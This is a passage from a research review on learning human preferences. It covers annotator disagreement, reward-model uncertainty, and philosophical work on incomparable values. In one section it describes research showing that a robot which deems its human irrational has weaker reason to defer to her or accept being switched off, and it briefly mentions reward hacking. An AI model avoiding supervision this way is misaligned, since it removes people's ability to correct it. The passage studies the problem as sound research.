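
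Even when everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, binary comparisons cannot reveal which types of people are in the population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style. Write β for a person's weights. If half the people have weights β and the other half have −β, the population splits evenly on every pair whatever β is, so no number of comparisons can reveal β.

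The same thing can happen when the groups are unequal. For A, B and C, the 60/40 population gives the same percentages on every pair as a population in which 20% share the majority's values and 80% are indifferent among all three options. Pairwise choices from strangers therefore cannot show whether a large minority holds opposite values.

Asking people to pick the best of three options can tell lasting disagreement from noise. In the 60/40 population, B is everyone's middle option, so only 12% choose it. In the other population, the indifferent people choose B a third of the time, so 29% choose it overall.

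Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012. Given infinitely many people, one choice per person from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. The theorem requires that extremely large weights be rare enough, that the options vary sufficiently in every feature, and that the options a person sees do not depend on that person's weights. It covers only rewards that are linear in the features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other rewards as an open question. Their term "ternary" refers to a choice among three options, not to a third answer such as "neither".

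Their result concerns the variety of values behind the choices, not how long that variety lasts, because one choice per person cannot show whether anyone would choose the same way again. If everyone's weights switched at random between β and −β from day to day, the population would produce the same three-way choices as one permanently divided between the two. The econometric model assumes that the variation comes from differences between people, and only repeated observations of the same people could test that assumption.

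Binary choices can also identify one person's weights if researchers can link many of them to that person and the pairs differ in enough ways. This is impractical for a detailed reward model because the number of different pairs has to grow with the number of features. Estimating each pair's choice probability also takes more than one answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-option idea on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases describing personality traits, and an algorithm used the choices to train a separate language model for each personality. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

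| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known personalities, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options instead of two improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, the case where the theory predicts that binary choices will fail. Accuracy still stayed well below what was possible when the personalities were known. Part of the improvement may simply come from getting more information per choice, since picking the best of three phrases reveals the results of two comparisons.

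### How a torn person comes to look irrational

Forced choices can also mislead a learner about one person. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational to a robot that learns from her choices. That is, she will seem to choose well only within the limits of her abilities.

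Suppose she cannot compare A with B but the interface requires an answer. She might pick A today and B next week. If the robot treats every choice as a preference, it concludes that she prefers A to B and also B to A, which violates a basic rule of rational preference. She could also appear to contradict herself without seeing the same question twice. Let A⁺ be a slightly improved version of A, which she prefers to A but still cannot compare with B. If she picks B over A⁺ and A over B, her choices form a cycle, which will happen one time in four if she picks at random in both comparisons with B. Her actual preferences are consistent, because she does not rank B against either version of A.

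Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can act on its own judgement, do nothing, or defer to a human, who can approve its plan or switch it off. Earlier work on this game showed that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and considers her irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human, but that with a boundedly rational human it must model its own uncertainty about her utility function to do so. A robot that mistakes her inability to compare two options for an error may therefore have a weaker reason to leave the decision to her. To avoid this mistake, they drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

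A Bradley–Terry learner would probably treat her as indifferent, because it would fit a gap near 0 between A and B. Asking about A⁺ as well would expose the difference. She splits evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B, so the learner would predict an even split between A⁺ and A, but she always picks A⁺. However, an evenly divided population in which everyone has a firm view about B would produce the same three percentages. The learner can conclude that a person is torn only if the data identify the answers as coming from one person.

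### Stable answers that do not reflect stable values

The repeat method assumes that people answer independently the second time, given their own fixed probabilities. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose everyone has a gap of 0.31, and half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. The same person's two answers would then differ 24.4% of the time, and the estimate of τ would be 0.49, although the true value is 0. Waiting longer between the two questions would reduce the effect of memory, but it would also give people more time to change their minds, which would lower the estimate of τ.

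People may also stick to an arbitrary choice to seem consistent. If nobody can compare A with B, but everyone picks one at random and stays with it, their repeated answers will look like those of a population split into two firm camps. An abstain button would help catch this error, because the estimates of τ and α would both be 1. The limits on τ and α rule out that combination, so at least one assumption must be wrong. This check would not catch the error from memory, because a τ of 0.49 with no abstentions is possible.

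Even a correct estimate of τ does not show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues warn that stable variation may come from different evaluation rubrics or interpretations of the task rather than from different values. Suppose the instructions ask which answer is better, and one annotator takes "better" to mean more accurate while another takes it to mean better written. They may disagree every time they see the same pair, even if both care equally about accuracy and style. One way to check is to define "better" in the instructions and measure τ again. If τ falls sharply, much of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant.

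## Does human disagreement persist, and does a reward model's spread measure it?

Some human disagreement persists when researchers ask more people and vary the context they provide, though much of the disagreement about chatbot answers comes from vague requests and differing tastes in style. There is no good evidence that a reward model's epistemic spread measures this disagreement. In the closest direct test, which used photographs of faces, spread and disagreement were uncorrelated. Models trained to predict how much annotators will disagree do better, but their predictions are rough, especially for preferences between chatbot answers.

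### More raters and more context

Adding raters makes the estimate of a split more precise but does not shrink the split. If 60% of people prefer A, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with 5 raters, 7 with 50 and 2 with 500. A split that appeared only by chance in a small sample would tend to disappear as the sample grew.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between people persists. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. For each pair, 50 people rated on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. For example, if a woman has her feet in the water at a beach, she is almost certainly outdoors, but she may or may not have brown hair. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained,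 with an average of 39 ratings each.

For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One model was a single bell curve, as one would expect with one right answer and some noise. The other could combine several bell curves, which allows for separate camps of raters. For most pairs, the second model predicted the held-back ratings no better than the first. But where the two differed, the second was usually better, so the camps it found also appeared among new raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that disagreements very often persist as ratings accumulate and as the amount of context varies.

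Each person rated a given pair only once, however, so this shows that a population's disagreement is reproducible, not that it is persistent.

The raters all lived in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand, and they judged inferences rather than values. The study therefore shows that people can stay divided even on a task where differences in values seem to matter little, but it does not show how far moral values differ between countries.

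Raters also worked independently, so the study did not test the effect of discussion. Discussion could resolve a disagreement by revealing that two people had understood a sentence differently, or hide one if people went along with the group. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to collect private answers before the discussion, right after it and some weeks later.

### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

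*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

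Those rates do not themselves show persistent disagreement. If everyone had the same reward gap of 2 and followed the Bradley–Terry model, four annotators would still fail to agree on 40% of pairs because of random inconsistency. (The comparison is rough, since MultiPref also allowed ties.)

Most of the disagreements have an understandable cause, which is the stronger evidence that they aren't noise. Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

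| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
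| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one ambiguous case, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated a database's command line. Asking the user a follow-up question could settle which response was better without changing anyone's values.

Disagreements over length may last longer. Two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and some people will probably always prefer the short one. But this is hardly a conflict between value systems, and a user who wants a short answer can ask for one. Disagreement over whether a chatbot should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet is much closer to a conflict of values.

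Safety caused none of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 but 16% of those in MultiPref, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The proportion of disagreement that concerns values therefore depends heavily on which prompts a dataset contains. It also depends on how the researchers interpreted each pair, and the annotators might have given different reasons for their own choices.

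### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair of responses and others on every annotator's choice. On 500 held-out examples from each dataset, both kinds of model gave contested pairs reward differences similar to those of agreed pairs. Training on every annotator's choice should have produced smaller differences for contested pairs, because the best-fitting difference is small when annotators are divided.

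The researchers also tested whether a small reward difference identifies a contested pair. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a method rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5. Models that give each response a single reward, including two large publicly available ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's choice did not raise the score to 0.5 in either dataset.

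Models that predict a distribution of rewards scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The best one predicted the share of annotators who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, then multiplied the shares for 1 and 5. A response that 30% of people would score 1 and another 30% would score 5 gets 0.09 on this measure, while a response that 1% would score 1 and 60% would score 5 gets 0.006. Another model predicted a mean and a variance for each response, and learned separately from ties, slight preferences and strong preferences. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed distributional preference learning. The version of it that uses normal distributions scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the same two datasets, and predicted the choices much less accurately.

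Even the best score, 0.65, means the method puts a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Language models that act as judges can have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner for 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. It did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, with 57% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues also used their best model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time.

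### Why confidence is different from epistemic spread

Some classifiers do seem less confident about contested items. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers to detect offensive or hateful posts in three social media datasets. The training data included only the majority label for each post, not how many annotators had agreed with it. The classifiers' confidence still correlated with agreement among annotators, with coefficients of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45.

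The same average prediction can come with very different amounts of epistemic spread. Suppose ten models all predict a 58% chance that a person will choose A. Each prediction is uncertain, but there is no spread. If five models instead predict 95% and the other five predict 21%, the average is still 58%, but the predictions differ widely. The total variance of the choice is 0.244 in both cases. *RewardUQ* splits this variance into a part from the randomness of choices and a part from differences between the models. In the first case, all of the variance comes from randomness. In the second, 0.107 comes from randomness and 0.137 from differences between the models.

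Anand and colleagues use "confidence" in a narrower sense, to mean the probability a classifier gives to the majority label, averaged over successive passes through the training data. A classifier that consistently gives the majority label 5% has low confidence in this sense, even though it assigns a 95% probability to that label being wrong. They also measure "variability", which is how much the majority label's probability changes between passes. Variability describes how one model's predictions changed during training, whereas epistemic spread describes how many different models would still fit the data.

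The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result may therefore come partly from the measures. A small reward gap indicates indecision regardless of which response the majority chose, whereas the confidence measure used by Anand and colleagues also falls when the classifier favours the minority's label. The tasks also differ. A contested post may combine an insulting word with a harmless message, and a classifier can learn that such posts are hard to label. The reason people disagree about a pair of chatbot answers may be harder to detect from the text.

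Anand and colleagues also trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. On posts where the majority-label classifier's confidence was below 0.5, this model's confidence was higher for minority labels than for majority labels. They interpret this to mean that majority voting had thrown away useful information about how particular people judge.

### Predicting how much people will disagree

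A more direct approach is to train or prompt a model to estimate how annotators split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, did this for hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences. If a model predicts that a share p of annotators will choose a label, the predicted variance is p(1 − p). They compared this with the variance of the real labels. The table gives the correlations for 1,000 random examples of each task.

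| Method | Chatbot preferences (HelpSteer2) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on shares of human labels | 0.003 | 0.426 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on shares of human labels | 0.020 | 0.554 |
| Best prompted language model | 0.230 | 0.461 |

A correlation of 0.554 accounts for about 31% of the variation in disagreement, and one of 0.230 for about 5%. The two fine-tuned models were small and trained on thousands of examples, each with several human labels. This training helped a great deal with hate speech but hardly at all with chatbot preferences.

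The fine-tuned models did much better in another of Ni and colleagues' tests, but their low error there does not show that they can tell which examples are contested. The test used only examples where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points and would usually be closer. On HelpSteer2, ModernBERT's predictions of the minority's share were off by an average of 9 points, against 18 for the best prompted model.

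Where annotators were narrowly divided, language models trained to reason towards a single correct answer predicted the split less well than ordinary chat models in 82% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues examined a sample of the reasoning and found that the reasoning from these models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The chat models' reasoning took more account of people's different backgrounds.

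In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) found moderate correlations (about 0.3 to 0.45) between predicted and observed variance in ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic text. Training a model on the full distribution of ratings gave only slightly higher correlations than training it on yes-or-no versions of them.

Their models had particular trouble with items that divided people into opposing camps. They define an opposition index,

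2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where the three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. It equals 1 when half the annotators choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 when one of the ends is empty. For items with a true index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. One such item was a tweet joking that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day, which three people called offensive and three did not. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that extreme opposition may partly reflect ideology or personal experience, which a model cannot infer from the text.

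Small numbers of annotators also limit these correlations. If people split 60/40 on an item, four annotators will all give the same label 16% of the time. A model that correctly predicted the split would then appear wrong about that item.

Developers who only want to estimate pooled shares don't need several labels per item. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to estimate the share of annotators who would prefer each answer. One label on each of 50,000 prompts gave more accurate estimates than ten labels on each of 5,000, though the training methods also differed. The labels came from Gemini playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such shares, but not how well it would learn those of real people.

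### Separate outputs for ignorance and disagreement

Several designs measure a model's ignorance separately from disagreement among people. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) predicts a distribution of scores for each response to represent differences between people, and treats differences among several such models' predictions as a sign of ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses variance across an ensemble to measure ignorance and variance across annotators' scores to measure disagreement, then combines the two to adjust the score of each possible action. A low final score can therefore mean either that an action is unfamiliar or that people disagree about it, although these call for different responses.

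A reward model's "variance" output may not measure disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise choices alone do not determine the variance when each response has a normal distribution of rewards. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In their experiments, the model's means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little separate information.

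They fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, which record whether it is above a low quality threshold t₁ and a high one t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the probabilities of passing each threshold. The standard deviation is then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂),

and the mean is t₁ + s z₁. For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1.

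In practice, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the labels contain no direct information about how people differ over a response. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72% for a Bradley–Terry model to between 78% and 82%. But these tests did not measure whether the predicted variance was higher for responses people disagree about.

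### Does epistemic spread track human disagreement?

The closest direct test found comes from emotion recognition. In *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify facial expressions in photographs that at least ten people had labelled. To approximate a posterior, they switched off random parts of the network and recorded how its predictions for each photograph changed. They then calculated the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the emotions. The average of these entropies measured the uncertainty that remained within each version of the network. Subtracting it from the entropy of the average prediction gave the epistemic uncertainty.

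They then calculated how often two of a photograph's annotators would disagree. This rate of disagreement correlated with the uncertainty within each version (r = 0.301) but not with epistemic uncertainty (r = −0.027, p = 0.105). Some photographs of people with dark skin had high epistemic uncertainty even though the annotators agreed almost perfectly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the network's early training on pictures of celebrities, most of them white, which gave it too few examples of similar faces.

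Some evidence suggests that variance across an ensemble of reward models can reveal errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of five models' predicted choice probabilities on 37,614 pairs of responses. The variance averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble and a synthetic judge chose different responses, and 0.0057 where they chose the same one. Because the comparison used only one judge, it does not show that the variance tracks human disagreement.

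A limited search found no study that compares a reward model's posterior or ensemble variance with human disagreement as training data grow. A comparison at one dataset size could easily mislead. Suppose an exact Bayesian learner studies two pairs separately, one on which people split evenly and another on which 98% choose the same option. Whether the evenly split pair shows more or less spread than the other depends on how researchers measure spread.

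| Measure of spread | Comparisons of each pair | Even split | 98% choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the reward gap | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.24 |
| | 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Standard deviation of the predicted probability | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Entropy-based epistemic uncertainty | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| | 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |

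The spread of the reward gap is larger where people agree, the spread of the predicted probability is larger where they are divided, and the entropy-based measure is the same in both cases. All three shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but these relationships do not change. A steady correlation between spread and disagreement would therefore not show that the spread measures disagreement. Researchers would also have to check whether the spread stops shrinking.

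A suitable experiment would start with several hundred pairs of responses kept out of training. Researchers would ask 100 people about each pair twice, weeks apart, and let them decline to choose. The repeated answers would give an estimate of persistent disagreement τ, with a standard error of about 0.08 for a population like the 60/40 one. They would then train ensembles on 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000 choices from the same population, giving each model a different random resample.

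The most useful comparison would be between pairs with similar pooled splits but different τ. If the spread is epistemic, its standard deviation should roughly halve each time the data quadruple, whether τ is high or low. If the spread measures persistent disagreement, it should level off, at a higher value when τ is high. The researchers should also train ensembles on choices simulated from one fixed reward function. Any spread that levels off there must come from the training method or from something that cannot be identified from the choices, because the simulated population has no disagreement.

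## Should a set of admissible values stay the same as evidence grows?

A set of admissible values may change as people learn more, but a larger sample of choices is not in itself a reason to shrink it. Choices are evidence about which values people hold, and knowing more accurately how many people hold a value does not establish whether it is a legitimate standard.

### The argument in four steps

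1. People's choices are evidence about which value functions they hold.
2. More than one of those value functions is legitimate.
3. Neither the number of people who hold a value function nor the precision with which a learner knows that number affects its legitimacy.
4. So a larger sample of choices is not in itself a reason to remove a legitimate value function from the set.

The first step is empirical, but the second is normative, and no record of choices contains it. The third is partly normative too, since a strict majoritarian would reject it. If only the majority's values were legitimate, a larger sample could justify narrowing the set to one member, because it would show more reliably which values the majority holds.

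Suppose a learner can tell which group each person in the 60/40 population belongs to. As the sample grows, it will estimate each group's share more precisely, but there will still be two value functions. If both were admissible at the start, sampling more people gives no reason to drop either.

Persistent disagreement supports the first step but not the second. Defenders and opponents of slavery disagreed for generations, and asking each person the same question about it twice would probably have given a high τ. That would not have made the slaveholders' view a legitimate standard, and neither would a τ of zero if everyone surveyed had defended slavery.

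In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) traces this limit to David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to be. Spizzirri also points out that one recorded choice could express an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the learner. Spizzirri uses this argument against methods that treat a learned reward function as a fixed account of human values. But it limits pluralists just as much, because choices cannot show whether two values are both legitimate or only one is.

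### Unfinished and finished reasoning

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes two reasons why options may remain unranked. In Sen (2016), *Reason and Justice*, he calls incompleteness "tentative" if more information or thought might remove it, and "assertive" if it is the conclusion of the reasoning.

Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical example, starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Sen thinks one stack was very likely larger or more luscious, so the incompleteness in the donkey's ranking was tentative. His example of the other kind of incompleteness is Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may find good reasons for either choice and still be unable to rank them after adjusting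 his principles and particular judgments until they fit together, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He can still rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria, for example.

The spread of a reward posterior resembles tentative incompleteness, because both reflect something the learner or chooser has yet to find out. But a larger sample need not reduce tentative incompleteness, which for Sen includes cases where people have the information they need but have not managed to think the problem through. If Ashraf is in that position, ten thousand records of what other people would choose may not help him.

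The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Ashraf might believe he has finished reasoning when he has not considered some argument. Sen's distinction therefore defines what it would mean for a conflict to survive full reasoning, but it does not provide a test for whether a particular conflict would.

### Why two standards are not two hypotheses

Isaac Levi argues that rival standards cannot be true or false. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), two allies, George and Tony, have to agree on what to do in the Iraq War. They value the possible outcomes the same way but disagree about how likely each one is. To deliberate without assuming that either is right, they retreat to a shared position in which both men's probabilities are permissible.

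Suppose George thinks that staying the course has an 80% chance of success and Tony thinks it has a 20% chance. If they treated the two figures as rival hypotheses and gave each a probability of one half, they would be committed to a 50% chance of success. That is a third definite opinion, which neither of them held, so they would no longer be suspending judgement between their original views. Levi concludes that the two probability functions are permissible without being possibly true, and he notes that he extended this conclusion to value judgements in earlier books.

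The argument applies to someone who is torn between value gaps of +2 and −2. If she gives the first a probability of 60% and takes the average, she gets +0.4. This replaces her conflict with a mild preference for A, which she does not have.

The argument is less compelling for values than for probabilities. Someone could be unsure which of two moral views is correct without thinking they should hold the average of the two. Averaging also requires the two value functions to share a scale, which probabilities do automatically. But the case for admissible sets does not depend on this argument, because Sen's version allows judgements of value to be true or false.

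A permissible set may also contain standards that nobody brought to the discussion. Levi requires the set to be convex, which means that if two value functions are permissible, so is every weighted average of them. A set containing gaps of +2 and −2 would then contain every gap in between. The pooled learner's only answer, 0.31, would be one permissible compromise among many. Adding the averages does not change which options dominate others, since an average of positive gaps is positive.

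*Value Structures*, a chapter of Levi's 1986 book *Hard Choices*, gives an everyday example. Jones owes Smith money and can repay her in cash, by cheque or not at all. Under his obligation, both ways of repaying are better than not repaying, but cash and cheque are not ranked against each other, even as equals. If a learner watched Jones repay a thousand debts in cash, it would become very confident about his habits, but the payments would not show that his obligation required cash.

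### Values without a common measure

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy can conflict, and that no common measure can settle every conflict between them. In Spizzirri's account of Berlin, this is a fact about the values themselves and not a gap in anyone's knowledge, so a learner has no correct weighting to discover. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, where freedom of expression can conflict with users' safety. Spizzirri infers that no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes.

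That inference needs another premise because, as Ruth Chang points out in a paper also called *Hard Choices*, two things can lack a common unit and still be easy to rank. A lifetime achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both contributions. Sen makes the same point about a person who loves bananas and hates apples. The term "incommensurable" adds to the confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two things incommensurable only if neither is better and they are not equally good, a much stronger condition than having no common unit.

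Chang argues that some pairs of options satisfy the stronger condition. She holds that the options in a typical hard choice are on a par, which means they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity is a relation between the options, so learning more about them need not remove it. An admissible set can represent parity by leaving the two options unranked. It would represent complete incomparability in the same way, so it does not settle whether Chang is right to call such options comparable.

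A pluralist still has to exclude some value functions. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, enjoyment, but people have no difficulty ranking the two. If the set contained a value function based only on cake, the options would be unranked. Berlin himself rejected relativism, and the four-step argument does not require the set to include every value that somebody holds or could imagine.

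### Two meanings of an uncertain objective

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) recommends "uncertain objectives" for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. An uncertain objective can be a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over complete rankings. The two look alike because neither commits the system to a single complete ranking.

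Eckersley starts from impossibility results in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. A simplified example has three possible worlds. In Happy, a small population lives very well. In Mixed, the same people live slightly better still, and a huge number of others have lives barely worth living. In Equal, there are as many people as in Mixed, and all have the same low welfare, slightly above that of the poorest people in Mixed. Three intuitions about these worlds are attractive:

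- Mixed is at least as good as Happy, because it improves everyone's life in Happy and adds only lives worth living.
- Equal is at least as good as Mixed, because it removes inequality and helps a huge number of people.
- Happy is better than Equal, because a huge number of barely worthwhile lives does not make up for the loss of very good ones.

The intuitions form a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all of them. Leaving only one pair unranked doesn't solve this, because the other two comparisons imply a ranking of that pair. For example, if Mixed is at least as good as Happy and Equal is at least as good as Mixed, then Equal is at least as good as Happy, so Happy and Equal can't be the only unranked pair. The same is true of the other two pairs. Eckersley proves that escaping a cycle of any length in this way requires at least two uncertain comparisons.

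He also proves that at least one of the three intuitions has at least a one-third probability of being violated. Every complete ranking of the three worlds violates at least one intuition, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1. With a cycle of n comparisons, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

Assigning probabilities to rankings assumes that one ranking is correct, even if nobody can ever find out which. If the system did find out, its uncertainty would disappear, and at least one of the intuitions would turn out to be false. For a person who is torn between objectives, full information may leave the same two comparisons unresolved. Eckersley describes the partial order as representing someone who is "torn between objectives", but also as reporting that a comparison "cannot be known with certainty", which suggests ignorance.

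The difference affects what a system should do next. For an unranked pair, Eckersley suggests, among other options, asking a human supervisor, choosing at random, or doing research to break the tie. Research could find a hidden ranking if one exists. Otherwise, it might still lead people to change their values, but it cannot show which of the existing standards was correct.

The theorem also does not show that any of the conflicting intuitions is legitimate. Some philosophers accept that Equal is better than Happy, which allows a complete ranking. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into an AI system now, because people are very uncertain and have not reached a political consensus. That is a good reason for caution, but someone could accept it and still believe that one complete ranking is correct.

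### Moral realism and the wisdom of crowds

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can argue that when two people rank A and B in opposite ways, at least one is wrong, just as at least one would be wrong if they gave different dates for an eclipse. The spread of human values would then be much like the spread of a posterior. The history of slavery supports this view, because one side of a long and sincere disagreement was making a terrible moral mistake, and a realist can ask why Ashraf's problem should be different.

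Under realism, the number of people can also matter. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority among 101 people is right about 98% of the time. On these assumptions, a larger sample would be a reason to shrink the set to one member.

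But the choices cannot confirm those assumptions. Suppose 60% of people choose A, however many people the researchers ask. This could be because A is better and each person has a 60% chance of recognizing that, or because B is better and a widespread prejudice leaves each person with only a 40% chance of recognizing it. Both explanations predict the same data, so a researcher needs some independent reason to think that people's moral judgements are reliable before choosing between them. Shared upbringing and propaganda can also make people's errors depend on one another, and then asking more people may not correct them.

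A realist could believe that the objectively correct ranking of options is partial. Sen considers three options, where x and y are both better than z but neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. Every comparison still has a correct answer, since "x is better than z" is true and "x is at least as good as y" is false. Sen argues that this is compatible with the strong realism about reasons that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon defends.

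A realist who believes in one correct, complete ranking should reject the second step of the argument. On that view, the set contains candidates for that ranking and should shrink as moral evidence accumulates. The disagreement is then about whether additional choices count as moral evidence.

### Is the ranking only hidden?

Some philosophers and decision theorists think that options which seem incomparable always have a ranking that the chooser cannot see. They can explain the small improvement test without giving up complete rankings. Someone holding a stone in each hand may be unable to feel which is heavier, even after a friend adds a gram to one, although both stones have definite weights. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist (Raz's example) might likewise fail to notice a definite ranking.

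Chang's reply begins with a choice where a hidden ranking is less plausible. A diner tries lemon sorbet and apple pie, and judges that neither tastes better to her right now. Whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but she still doesn't find the pie tastier than the sorbet. If the improvement is too small to notice, the cook can add more cream and some cinnamon. Chang argues that the diner has authority over how things taste to her, so there is no further fact for her to discover. Chang says the same about a patient deciding whether a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headaches would hurt more.

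For other choices, Chang argues that people need only practical certainty, which depends on the stakes. A person walking to work can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights to keep going, but they would need to be much surer that they hadn't left a baby in the car. She thinks that, by this standard, people can sometimes be certain enough that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

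This reply is most convincing for choices between desserts. Few people would claim the same authority over which career makes a better life, and Chang's own standard requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. Wang thinks that Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, would still face a hard choice even if he could predict exactly what he would achieve either way. Wang says that most philosophers in the field agree, but explicitly does not argue against the opposing view. There may therefore still be hidden rankings of the options in many of the choices that matter most.

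If hidden rankings exist, more choices might help to reveal them. With the two stones, we could identify the heavier one from thousands of guesses, because people often guess slightly better than chance even when they feel no difference. A scale can confirm that the guesses depend on weight, but no such instrument exists for careers. If people choose law slightly more often, the reason could be a hidden fact about which career is better, or just that they are more familiar with lawyers. As with Condorcet's theorem, a larger sample tells us more about the ranking only if choices match it at least slightly more often than chance, and we cannot establish that from the choices alone.

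### Would reflection bring people together?

Another possibility is that people's values would converge if they knew all the relevant facts, put aside their own interests and thought for long enough. On this view, the true target of value learning is the values people would reach through this reflection, and they disagree now because they haven't reached them. The view is somewhat plausible because information and argument settle many disputes. It also doesn't require moral facts to exist independently of human judgement.

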